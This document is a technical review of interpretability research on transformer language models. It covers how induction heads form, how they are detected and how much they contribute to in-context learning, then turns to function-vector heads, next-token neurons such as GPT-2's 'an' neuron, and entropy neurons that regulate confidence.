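An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence from earlier in the text. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, illustrate it with the phrase "vintage cars". After the phrase has appeared once, an induction head raises the logit of "cars" when "vintage" appears again. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers, connected by key composition, and researchers can trace all of it through the weights of small models.

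### Two heads and one repeated phrase

Take the text "vintage cars and vintage", with each word as one token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token forward. If $e_j$ is the embedding at position $j$, the head adds

$$u_j = e_{j-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

to the residual stream at position $j$. The stream at "cars" then holds a transformed copy of "vintage" as well as "cars" itself. The copy lies in different directions from an ordinary token embedding, so a later head can tell a position that comes after "vintage" from a position that contains "vintage".

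The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the last position comes from the current token, "vintage", and its keys come from the copies that the previous-token head wrote. In the earlier expansion of the attention score, this is the term with $u_j$ alone:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{e_i W_{QK}\, u_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{e_i\, W_{QK} \big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^{\top} e_{j-1}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

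The score depends on whether the current token matches the token before position $j$. Suppose it is 5 when the two are the same and 0 otherwise. From the second "vintage", the score is 5 for "cars" and 0 for the other three positions. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$, softmax gives "cars" a weight of $148.4 / 151.4 \approx 0.98$. If the OV circuit raises the logit of an attended token by 6 times its weight, the logit of "cars" rises by about 5.9 and that of "and" by about 0.04.

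The word "cars" does not affect its own score. In "vintage wine and vintage", the head would attend to the same position and promote "wine". The rule therefore works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

One attention layer cannot do this in the same way. Its keys come straight from the embeddings, and the embedding of "cars" is the same whatever word precedes it. A head could still attend from "vintage" to "cars" because the two words often go together, but it would do so just as strongly in "old cars and vintage". More heads in the same layer would not help, because they cannot read one another's output. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that a single layer can do the task only if the model is exponentially wider.

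GPT-2 seems to have a second way of performing induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that an earlier head attends from the second "vintage" to the first and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, to "cars". This is query composition, and it needs position information in the residual stream, which models with rotary encodings do not put there.

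In a comment published with that paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported testing the mechanism directly by replacing the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. For the first head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. These rules therefore explain nearly all of the first head's effect on loss, but leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained. Some heads in GPT-2 Small match even longer prefixes, and larger models can spread the previous-token step over several heads.

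### How researchers find induction heads

The usual test, as in the TransformerLens workflow, uses random tokens followed by an exact copy. Neither grammar nor word frequency helps to predict such text, so a head that attends to the right place must be using the repetition. If the first copy fills positions 1 to $N$, the prefix-matching score is

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

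The score is the average weight that the head gives to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. If a sequence of five tokens is repeated once, positions 6 to 9 should attend to positions 2 to 5, and weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.8. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the score this way and uses 1,000 tokens repeated once, while Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens in four copies. Scores from these tests are not strictly comparable, because a longer text gives the head many more positions to spread its attention over.

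Heads with high scores are easy to find. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Crosbie and Shutova found scores up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, where about 3% of the heads scored at least 0.3.

Prefix matching concerns only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to. To measure this, they convert the head's output on random tokens directly into logits, subtract the mean and discard the negative values. The copying score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, depends on how the remaining increase is split between the attended token and other tokens in the sequence. In their largest models, a few heads scored high on prefix matching but negative on copying. Many later studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's,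 select heads by prefix matching alone, so they may include some such heads.

Researchers can also test for copying without running the model. Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a table of token effects:

$$M = W_E W_{OV} W_U.$$

Leaving normalisation aside, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the amount that full attention to token $a$ adds to the logit of token $b$. An eigenvector of $M$ with a positive eigenvalue is a mixture of tokens that raises the logits of that same mixture. A head that copies should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, which one can summarise as

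$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}.$$

The ratio is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. Three matrices for a vocabulary of two tokens show how far one can trust it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first matrix, attending to a token mainly raises that token's own logit. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the ratio is 1. In the second, attending to either token raises only the other token's logit. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the ratio is 0. The third has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its ratio is also 1, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. A high ratio is good evidence of copying but does not prove it.

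The same idea applies to the matching step, where positive eigenvalues mean that the induction head attends more to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that these calculations from the weights agreed well with the scores from random tokens. In larger models the weights are much harder to interpret because MLPs also change the heads' inputs, so researchers rely on the random-token scores.

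### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much better the model predicts text after it has seen more of it. With $L_n$ for the average loss at the $n$th token (the negative log probability of the correct token), and the sign chosen so that a larger number means more in-context learning, the score is

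$$L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The in-context learning score is the gain in the correct token's log probability from token 50 to token 500. In every ordinary model with at least two layers, this score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their scores stayed low.

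The predictions changed as they would if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. It came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was only 1–2% of training. Aoyama and colleagues later found that the timing depends on the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence):

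$$N_{\text{tokens}} \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 46 million tokens with a batch size of 16, and after about 410 million with a batch size of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

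Induction heads also depend on the training text. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of text chunks with repeated pairs of tokens, the heads were weaker but formed no later. None formed when only 30% of chunks had repeated pairs, or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. But Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported in another comment on the 2022 paper that models easily learned induction from synthetic data with four-token contexts, so short contexts alone don't prevent it. Models seem to develop induction heads when their training text repeats itself often enough within a context to make the heads useful.

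### Six arguments and the models they cover

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They gave six arguments for this and described the evidence as preliminary and indirect.

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning improves | Correlation | All sizes, from two layers up |
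| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Intervention on the design | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Causal test | Small models only |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Individual examples | 13 billion parameters |
| The mechanism in the weights should improve later predictions | Reasoning from the weights | Small models without MLPs |
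| Small and large models behave alike in training | Extrapolation | Large models |

For the second argument, the researchers mixed each key with the key at the previous position, in a proportion that the model learned:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is between 0 and 1, and each head has its own $\alpha$. The modification gives a single layer information about the preceding token that it otherwise lacks. With it, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. Access to the preceding token is therefore enough to produce the jump in small models, though large models may also use other mechanisms.

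The ablations are the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also lowered the score, but Olsson and colleagues thought this only suggested that the heads were responsible for most of it, because removing a head can have complicated effects on an MLP that depends on it. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

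To test a head, the researchers removed its output but held every attention pattern at its value from an intact run. The test therefore leaves out the head's effect on where later heads attend, which is the main contribution of a previous-token head. Removing most of the other heads raised the score. The suggested explanation is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for which the context can help.

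The fourth argument is based on examples of individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended between English, French and German versions of a sentence, each time to the word that should come next. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching with random tokens but only 0.20 on copying, perhaps because later layers had to process its output. Another head worked on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, it placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples cannot show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

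The main weakness of the first and last arguments is that something else may cause both changes at once. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. In that case, many other useful combinations could appear alongside induction heads, especially in large models with many heads. The score is also a crude measure. After the phase change it was about 0.4 for nearly every model, from two layers to 40, although the large models predicted text much better. Most of their advantage came within the first ten tokens, before the part of the text that the score covers.

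### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova removed heads from two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several solved examples of a task followed by a new case. In one task, the model had to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it alternated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. They then took the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, and replaced their outputs with their averages. Accuracy fell to 59.7%. With 3% of heads removed, it was 51.5%, close to guessing. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at 79.7%.

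They also left those 3% of heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 58.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern, not from losing other things the heads might do. On ordinary language tasks, removing the heads brought few-shot performance close to the level without examples. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, where zeroing the top prefix-matching heads substantially reduced in-context learning. Half of the top 50 heads for speech were not among the top 50 for text.

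These results seemed to extend the 2022 hypothesis to larger models and to few-shot tasks. But a head with a high prefix-matching score may also have other functions, and removing the head removes those too.

### Function-vector heads

Copying cannot explain how models perform every few-shot task. If a prompt gives "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and then "Italy:", the answer does not appear in the prompt. The model has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then recall the right one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without any useful examples.

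To find these heads, researchers first average a head's output over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and replace the head's output with the average. The function-vector score is the gain in the correct answer's probability:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

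In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, with function-vector heads ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction in most models. In those models, removing many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

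Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of each kind of head while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between early and late loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. Much of the dispute thus came from using the name "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend partly on different heads.

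This probably also explains part of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's results. They did not protect function-vector heads, and their pattern tasks used labels such as "Foo" that always appeared in the prompt. Copying is much more useful in those tasks than in ones where the model has to recall the answer from memory.

Some function-vector heads may start as induction heads. In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. However, this does not explain why some function-vector heads had low induction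 scores throughout training. Removing induction heads during training would test the idea more directly.

A toy experiment suggests how part of the induction mechanism might be reused. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small model with two attention layers on prompts in which the same item had different labels under three different tasks. The item in question never appeared among the examples, so the model could not copy its label. Accuracy rose in three steps:

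- At first the model ignored the examples and was right 30–40% of the time, about what it could get by choosing among the three tasks at random.
- It then used the labels in the examples but not which items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
- Finally the first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer attended to these combined positions. Accuracy reached 100%.

The combining step closely resembles a previous-token head, which also combines two neighbouring tokens at one position. Minegishi and colleagues connect the middle stage to the odd finding that large models often benefit from examples even when the labels are random. The labels alone can sometimes narrow down the task.

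### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The translation head in the 2022 study raised the question of whether the same heads copy both exact text and meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that largely separate heads copy each. They tested which heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters copy whole words that span several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, might consist of "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output at the position just before "w" and measured the effect on the later prediction of "ax". A head that only copied the next token should affect "w", so an effect on "ax" suggests that the head carries information about the whole word.

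The heads with the largest effects attended to the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning. Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads. Ordinary token induction heads attended to the next token to copy, and the top heads of each kind overlapped little. But some heads did both, and a few appeared to copy either the next token or the next whole word, depending on the text.

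Ablation separated the two routes clearly in Llama-2-7B. Without its top token induction heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing its top concept induction heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy exactly. The model could copy lists of English words after either ablation, since both routes can do this. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9B had less clear effects.

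With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line expression that produces the same list. A model can lose the heads that copy exact tokens and still do well on a task that needs only the meaning of earlier text, which helps explain why earlier ablations could have such different effects. Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also found heads that use more than the identity of the preceding token, including one that matches rhymes.

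### How much induction heads explain

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) applied the method of protecting the other kind of head to three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer, another grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and the third applied a block of eight layers twice in each forward pass. In all three, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads, while the improvement from early to late tokens depended more on induction heads. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did for both abilities, so the balance between the two mechanisms depends partly on how a model is built and trained.

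The grown model also shows why removing one head at a time can mislead. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, and the duplicates still behaved much the same way, so if one is removed, several others can do similar work. Kapl and colleagues avoided this problem by removing up to 20% of heads together. The effect of removing induction heads grew steadily through the text, while the effect of removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off.

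Copying repeated sequences also depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing the top induction head with removing the MLP in the same layer, using a synthetic copying task. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. Zero-ablating an MLP can damage the model generally, so this result does not establish that the MLP is part of the copying mechanism. Still, given this comparison, a large drop after removing a head is not enough evidence to attribute the whole copying ability to that head.

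How much induction heads contribute depends on the model and the task. They explain nearly all of the improvement in loss from early to late tokens in small models without MLPs, and they remain important for that improvement and for exact copying in models with several billion parameters. On few-shot tasks in ordinary models above a billion parameters, function-vector heads account for most of the measured effect, and induction heads matter mainly when the prompt contains the answer or a close parallel to it. The original hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, now looks too strong for few-shot learning. It remains open for the loss-based measure in the largest models, because the biggest model in these ablation studies had 20 billion parameters and was tested only on few-shot accuracy.

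## Neurons that predict one word and the heads that activate them

Some MLP neurons mainly raise the logit of one word. Once researchers know how such a neuron affects the prediction, they can go straight to studying which attention heads activate it. The best-known example is a neuron for the word "an" in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model with 774 million parameters.

### The "an" neuron

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that the model has not yet produced. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied how GPT-2 makes this choice. They struggled to find a suitable prompt and switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, where one worked. The prompt describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence,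 it gave other continuations, such as "up", a higher probability than "an".

In the contrasting prompt, "lemon" replaces "apple", so the right article is "a". On the apple prompt, the logit lens showed a large jump towards "an" after the MLP in layer 31. Until then, the model had been moving towards "a", which is much more common. Miller and Neo then patched activations from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Two MLPs stood out, the one in layer 31 and the one in layer 0, which matters for almost any task.

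Miller and Neo then patched single neurons, which is possible because neurons in the same MLP do not take one another's outputs as input. Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the logit difference between the two prompts. Restoring the whole MLP recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added no net benefit. They were not sure why patching recovered only about half of the difference when the logit lens seemed to attribute nearly all of the effect to layer 31. They suggested that a later MLP pushes the prediction towards "a" in the lemon prompt, and that patching layer 31 does little to change this.

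Patching one pair of prompts gives little evidence about other text, so Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens from varied sources. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at activations above 10 it almost always was. This is probably because the neuron's output vector has a large dot product, which they call congruence, with the embedding of "an". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so apart from normalisation, each unit of activation adds this amount to the logit of "an".

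Other neurons promote more than one word. Neuron 1921 in layer 28, for example, promotes both "though" and "however", so its activation is a poorer guide to either word. GPT-2 Large also predicts "an" poorly despite having a neuron for it. The word occurred about 12,000 times in the test text, but the model made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times.

### What feeds the neuron

In the patching results, the attention sublayer in layer 26 seemed to bring information about "apple" to the position of "picked", but Miller and Neo set attention aside. When a reader asked what activates the neuron, they said they had roughly checked this by taking the dot product of the residual stream after each layer with the neuron's input vector. The dot product began to grow at layer 16, and no single layer before the neuron's own stood out. This was partly why they had not investigated further.

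The two observations are compatible. Patching detects only what differs between the apple and lemon prompts, while the dot product also reflects what they share, such as evidence that an article comes next. The MLPs after layer 26 may also have to convert "apple" into something like "starts with a vowel" before the neuron can use it. In that case, the head that moves the information would write little or nothing along the neuron's input vector.

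In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the same choice in the Qwen-3 models. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the coming word, "accountant", requires "an". They analysed each MLP with a transcoder, a network of sparse features trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting features for the coming word to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the model's mistakes, and this also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. An "an" neuron could plausibly act at the last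 stage, where the model promotes "an".

Only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". GPT-2 Large, which is about the size of the smallest Qwen-3 model, has a similar bias. The feature circuits take the attention patterns as given, so they show that "accountant" is available at "is" but not which heads brought the description of the job there.

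### From a neuron to its heads

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, developed a general procedure for finding the heads that activate such neurons. They call a neuron whose output vector closely matches one token's embedding a next-token neuron. To find them, they give each neuron $u$ a congruence score,

$$s_u = \max_t \; w_{\text{out},u} \cdot e_t,$$

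where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and the maximum is over the whole vocabulary. They selected the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and considered only those whose token is a whole word.

Because it takes a maximum, the score finds neurons that raise a word's logit and misses those that lower one. Neurons that lower a logit are common in these same layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, neurons promoting a group of tokens become more frequent from about the middle of the model, and suppressing neurons become much more frequent at the very end. A suppressing neuron tends to activate when the next word does belong to its group, which may keep the model from giving that word too high a probability. The procedure also misses the heads that activate these suppressing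 neurons.

For each next-token neuron, Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and academic writing, through the model and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most. They then cut words from the start of each passage as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation, and discarded any passage that was still longer than 100 tokens. A news article about a baseball team's new stadium shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and", with "go" as the next word.

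The next step splits the neuron's input among the heads, as in the "Dogs almost always" example, but includes heads from the neuron's own layer and all earlier layers. The head attribution score is $h_i \cdot w$, the dot product of a head's output at position $i$ with the neuron's input vector. Normalisation divides all these scores by the same number, so it does not change their order within a prompt.

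Neo and colleagues call a head "active" for a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average, so the label is relative. GPT-2 Large has 20 heads per layer, so a neuron in layer 31 can receive input from 640 heads. If their scores followed a normal distribution, about 15 heads would pass the threshold on every prompt, even one where attention hardly affected the neuron.

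To find heads that respond to a particular context, the researchers kept those active for 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts. They showed GPT-4 the prompts where a head was active and those where it was inactive, and asked it to describe the difference. For the "as" neuron, one head was active after "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not after "such as" or "so long as". GPT-4 described the active cases as phrases about an approximate time, a range or a comparison with some level.

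The "number" neuron had two heads of this kind. One was active in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and the other in identification phrases, such as "mobile number" and "passport number". The attribution scores separate these uses, which a list of the texts that most activate the neuron would mix. Neo and colleagues did not settle whether one head can also activate several neurons. Their examples suggest that it can, since head 519 appears both for "number" in rankings and for "as" in "as early as". However, the second case comes from an illustration that may be partly schematic.

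The procedure does not measure where these heads attend. The "as" head might attend to the first "as" in "as early as", but its output alone cannot confirm this. A researcher could check by splitting $h_i \cdot w$ further into contributions from each earlier position.

### How good the explanations are

To test an explanation, Neo and colleagues collected ten new prompts that strongly activate the neuron. GPT-4 had to predict from the explanation alone whether the head would be active for each one. The paper gives this formula for the explanation score:

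$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FP} + \frac{TN}{TN + FN}\right).$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of prompts that GPT-4 rightly and wrongly called active, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the same for inactive. The fractions in the formula are the shares of GPT-4's "active" and "inactive" answers that were correct. This does not match the text, which describes $E$ as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Those rates are $TP/(TP+FN)$ and $TN/(TN+FP)$, the shares of truly active and truly inactive prompts that GPT-4 identified.

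The researchers probably used the printed version, since they add a rule for cases where GPT-4 never gives one of the two answers. The score is then the other fraction alone. The true rates would not need this rule, because the researchers had already excluded test sets whose prompts were all active or all inactive.

Suppose two of the ten prompts are active, and an explanation is so unhelpful that GPT-4 answers "inactive" every time. The average of the true positive and true negative rates would be $\frac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = 0.5$, the value expected from guessing. Under the printed formula and its extra rule, the score is $8/10 = 0.8$. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the comparison with other neurons is essential.

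In GPT-2 Large, next-token neurons scored only slightly higher on average than randomly chosen neurons in the same layers (0.575 versus 0.558). The two distributions differed significantly ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$), but with enough pairs of heads and neurons, even a tiny difference is significant. Giving GPT-4 up to 30 prompts to explain instead of 20 lowered the mean for next-token neurons to 0.565, a drop of more than half the gap between the two kinds of neuron.

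Mean scores in two smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models ranged from 0.574 to 0.650. The paper reports scores for random neurons only in GPT-2 Large, so it is unclear how much of the higher scores is due to the choice of neurons. Neo and colleagues argue that the scores lean towards the high end in all these models, but in GPT-2 Medium they lean towards the low end.

Some heads could still recognise specific contexts even though the average is low. The "as" and "number" examples are persuasive when one reads the prompts. But with only ten test prompts per head, some heads will score well by luck, and the averages give little indication of how common the real cases are.

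Ablation provides separate evidence. When the researchers set a head's output to zero, the probability of the neuron's word fell more on prompts where the head was active than on those where it was not. The difference was significant in all three GPT-2 models, but the changes were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads, or backup heads that step in after the ablation, may make up for the loss. The test also cannot isolate the head's effect through the neuron, because ablation removes everything the head writes, including anything that affects the word's logit by another route. Path patching from the head to the neuron would better test the proposed route.

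GPT-4 failed to explain some heads that were active only when a phrase was repeated and the neuron's word was about to follow again, as in a text that contains "How many minutes are there" twice. These prompts resemble the ones that induction heads work on, yet GPT-4 described one head as responding to "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". In other cases it cited the greater length of the active prompts, which was often a by-product of how the researchers had shortened them. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the active prompts had no wording in common for GPT-4 to pick out. The usual test on repeated random tokens finds such heads easily. A low explanation score may therefore reflect a poor description rather than a head with no clear function.

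The procedure also covers only a neuron's strongest activations. Weak activations are much more common, and a head that distinguishes two uses of "number" when the neuron is very active may play no part in them.

### First-layer heads that average the context

Attribution is simpler in the first layer, where heads read only the embeddings of tokens and positions. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this to explain neurons that respond to the general character of a text. Six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention widely, with weights that decline slowly with distance and depend only weakly on the tokens. Gibson approximates the weight from position $n$ to position $i$ as

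$$a_{ni} \approx \frac{p_i \, g(t_i)}{\sum_{m \le n} p_m \, g(t_m)},$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that position $i$ would get if all tokens were the same, and $g(t_i)$ adjusts it for the token actually there. Both also depend on the token at position $n$, which Gibson fixes as "the" for the analysis. This approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.

The sum in the denominator normally makes attention hard to predict from the weights, since it depends on every token in the text. For these heads, however, it is an average over so many tokens that it stays fairly stable. Suppose that $p$ is spread evenly over 400 positions and that $g$ varies independently from token to token, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The standard deviation of the average is then only $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. Gibson therefore replaced the denominators with values measured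 once on an ordinary "calibration text". The combined contribution of the six heads to a neuron's input becomes

$$\sum_{i \le n} p_i \, c(t_i),$$

in which $c(t)$ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. In effect, every token in the preceding text casts a vote for or against the neuron, and closer tokens count for more.

For neuron 704, the strongest positive votes come from tokens such as "favour", "colour", "London" and "NHS", and the strongest negative ones from "favor", "color", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron activates on Commonwealth English rather than American English. Each vote is weak evidence, but a few hundred together can show which variety a text uses. Other neurons that Gibson found this way respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

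This reverses the usual order of a neuron study, which starts from the texts that activate the neuron. The token votes, which come from the weights apart from the denominators, suggest in advance which texts should activate the neuron. Neuron 704 was never active on the calibration text.

Gibson checked the approximation against the real output of the six heads on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation across neurons was about 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 alone would leave only about 10% unexplained, so the estimates must also be somewhat wrong in level or scale. For example, the Bible has an unusual proportion of very common words such as "the" and "of", which changes the denominators, and the approximation consistently underestimated how strongly the heads drive a neuron for religious text. Calibrating on a more similar text should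 help.

These results are strong for a method that needs so little data, but they cover only the first layer of one small model. Later heads read vectors that already mix information from many tokens, so a fixed vote for each token no longer describes what those heads contribute. With rotary position encodings, a head's preference between two tokens may also change with their distance, which makes position and content harder to separate.

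### Induction heads and confidence

Heads can also act through neurons that promote no particular word. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on any logit. When they increased its activation, the ranking of the possible next tokens stayed largely the same, but the probabilities became more even. They called it an entropy neuron, since entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible tokens.

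*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output still makes the final vector longer, which increases its spread. The last normalisation step divides the vector by that spread, so all the logits shrink together.

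Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron doubles the spread that the final layer norm divides by, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the prediction is much less confident. Direct logit attribution would attribute almost nothing to this neuron, because it treats the spread as fixed.

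These neurons have an obvious use in repeated text, where induction heads can make a model very confident that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens, repeated each one once, and recorded six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. The activations of four of them changed substantially in the second copy. When they prevented the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

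To test whether induction heads cause this, the researchers made them attend only to the first token, which effectively switches them off. Switching off the strongest induction head, in layer 5, clearly lowered the neuron's activation. Switching off either of the next two alone had little effect, but switching off all three lowered the activation almost to its level in the first copy. On repeated text, induction heads therefore seem both to promote the token that followed last time and to activate a neuron that makes the model less certain of it.

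The second effect reduces the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. In one web text about skin treatments, GPT-2 Small predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had misspelt the word as "Mesotheraphy". The entropy neuron was active there and reduced the loss from the wrong prediction. It slightly increases the loss on correct predictions.

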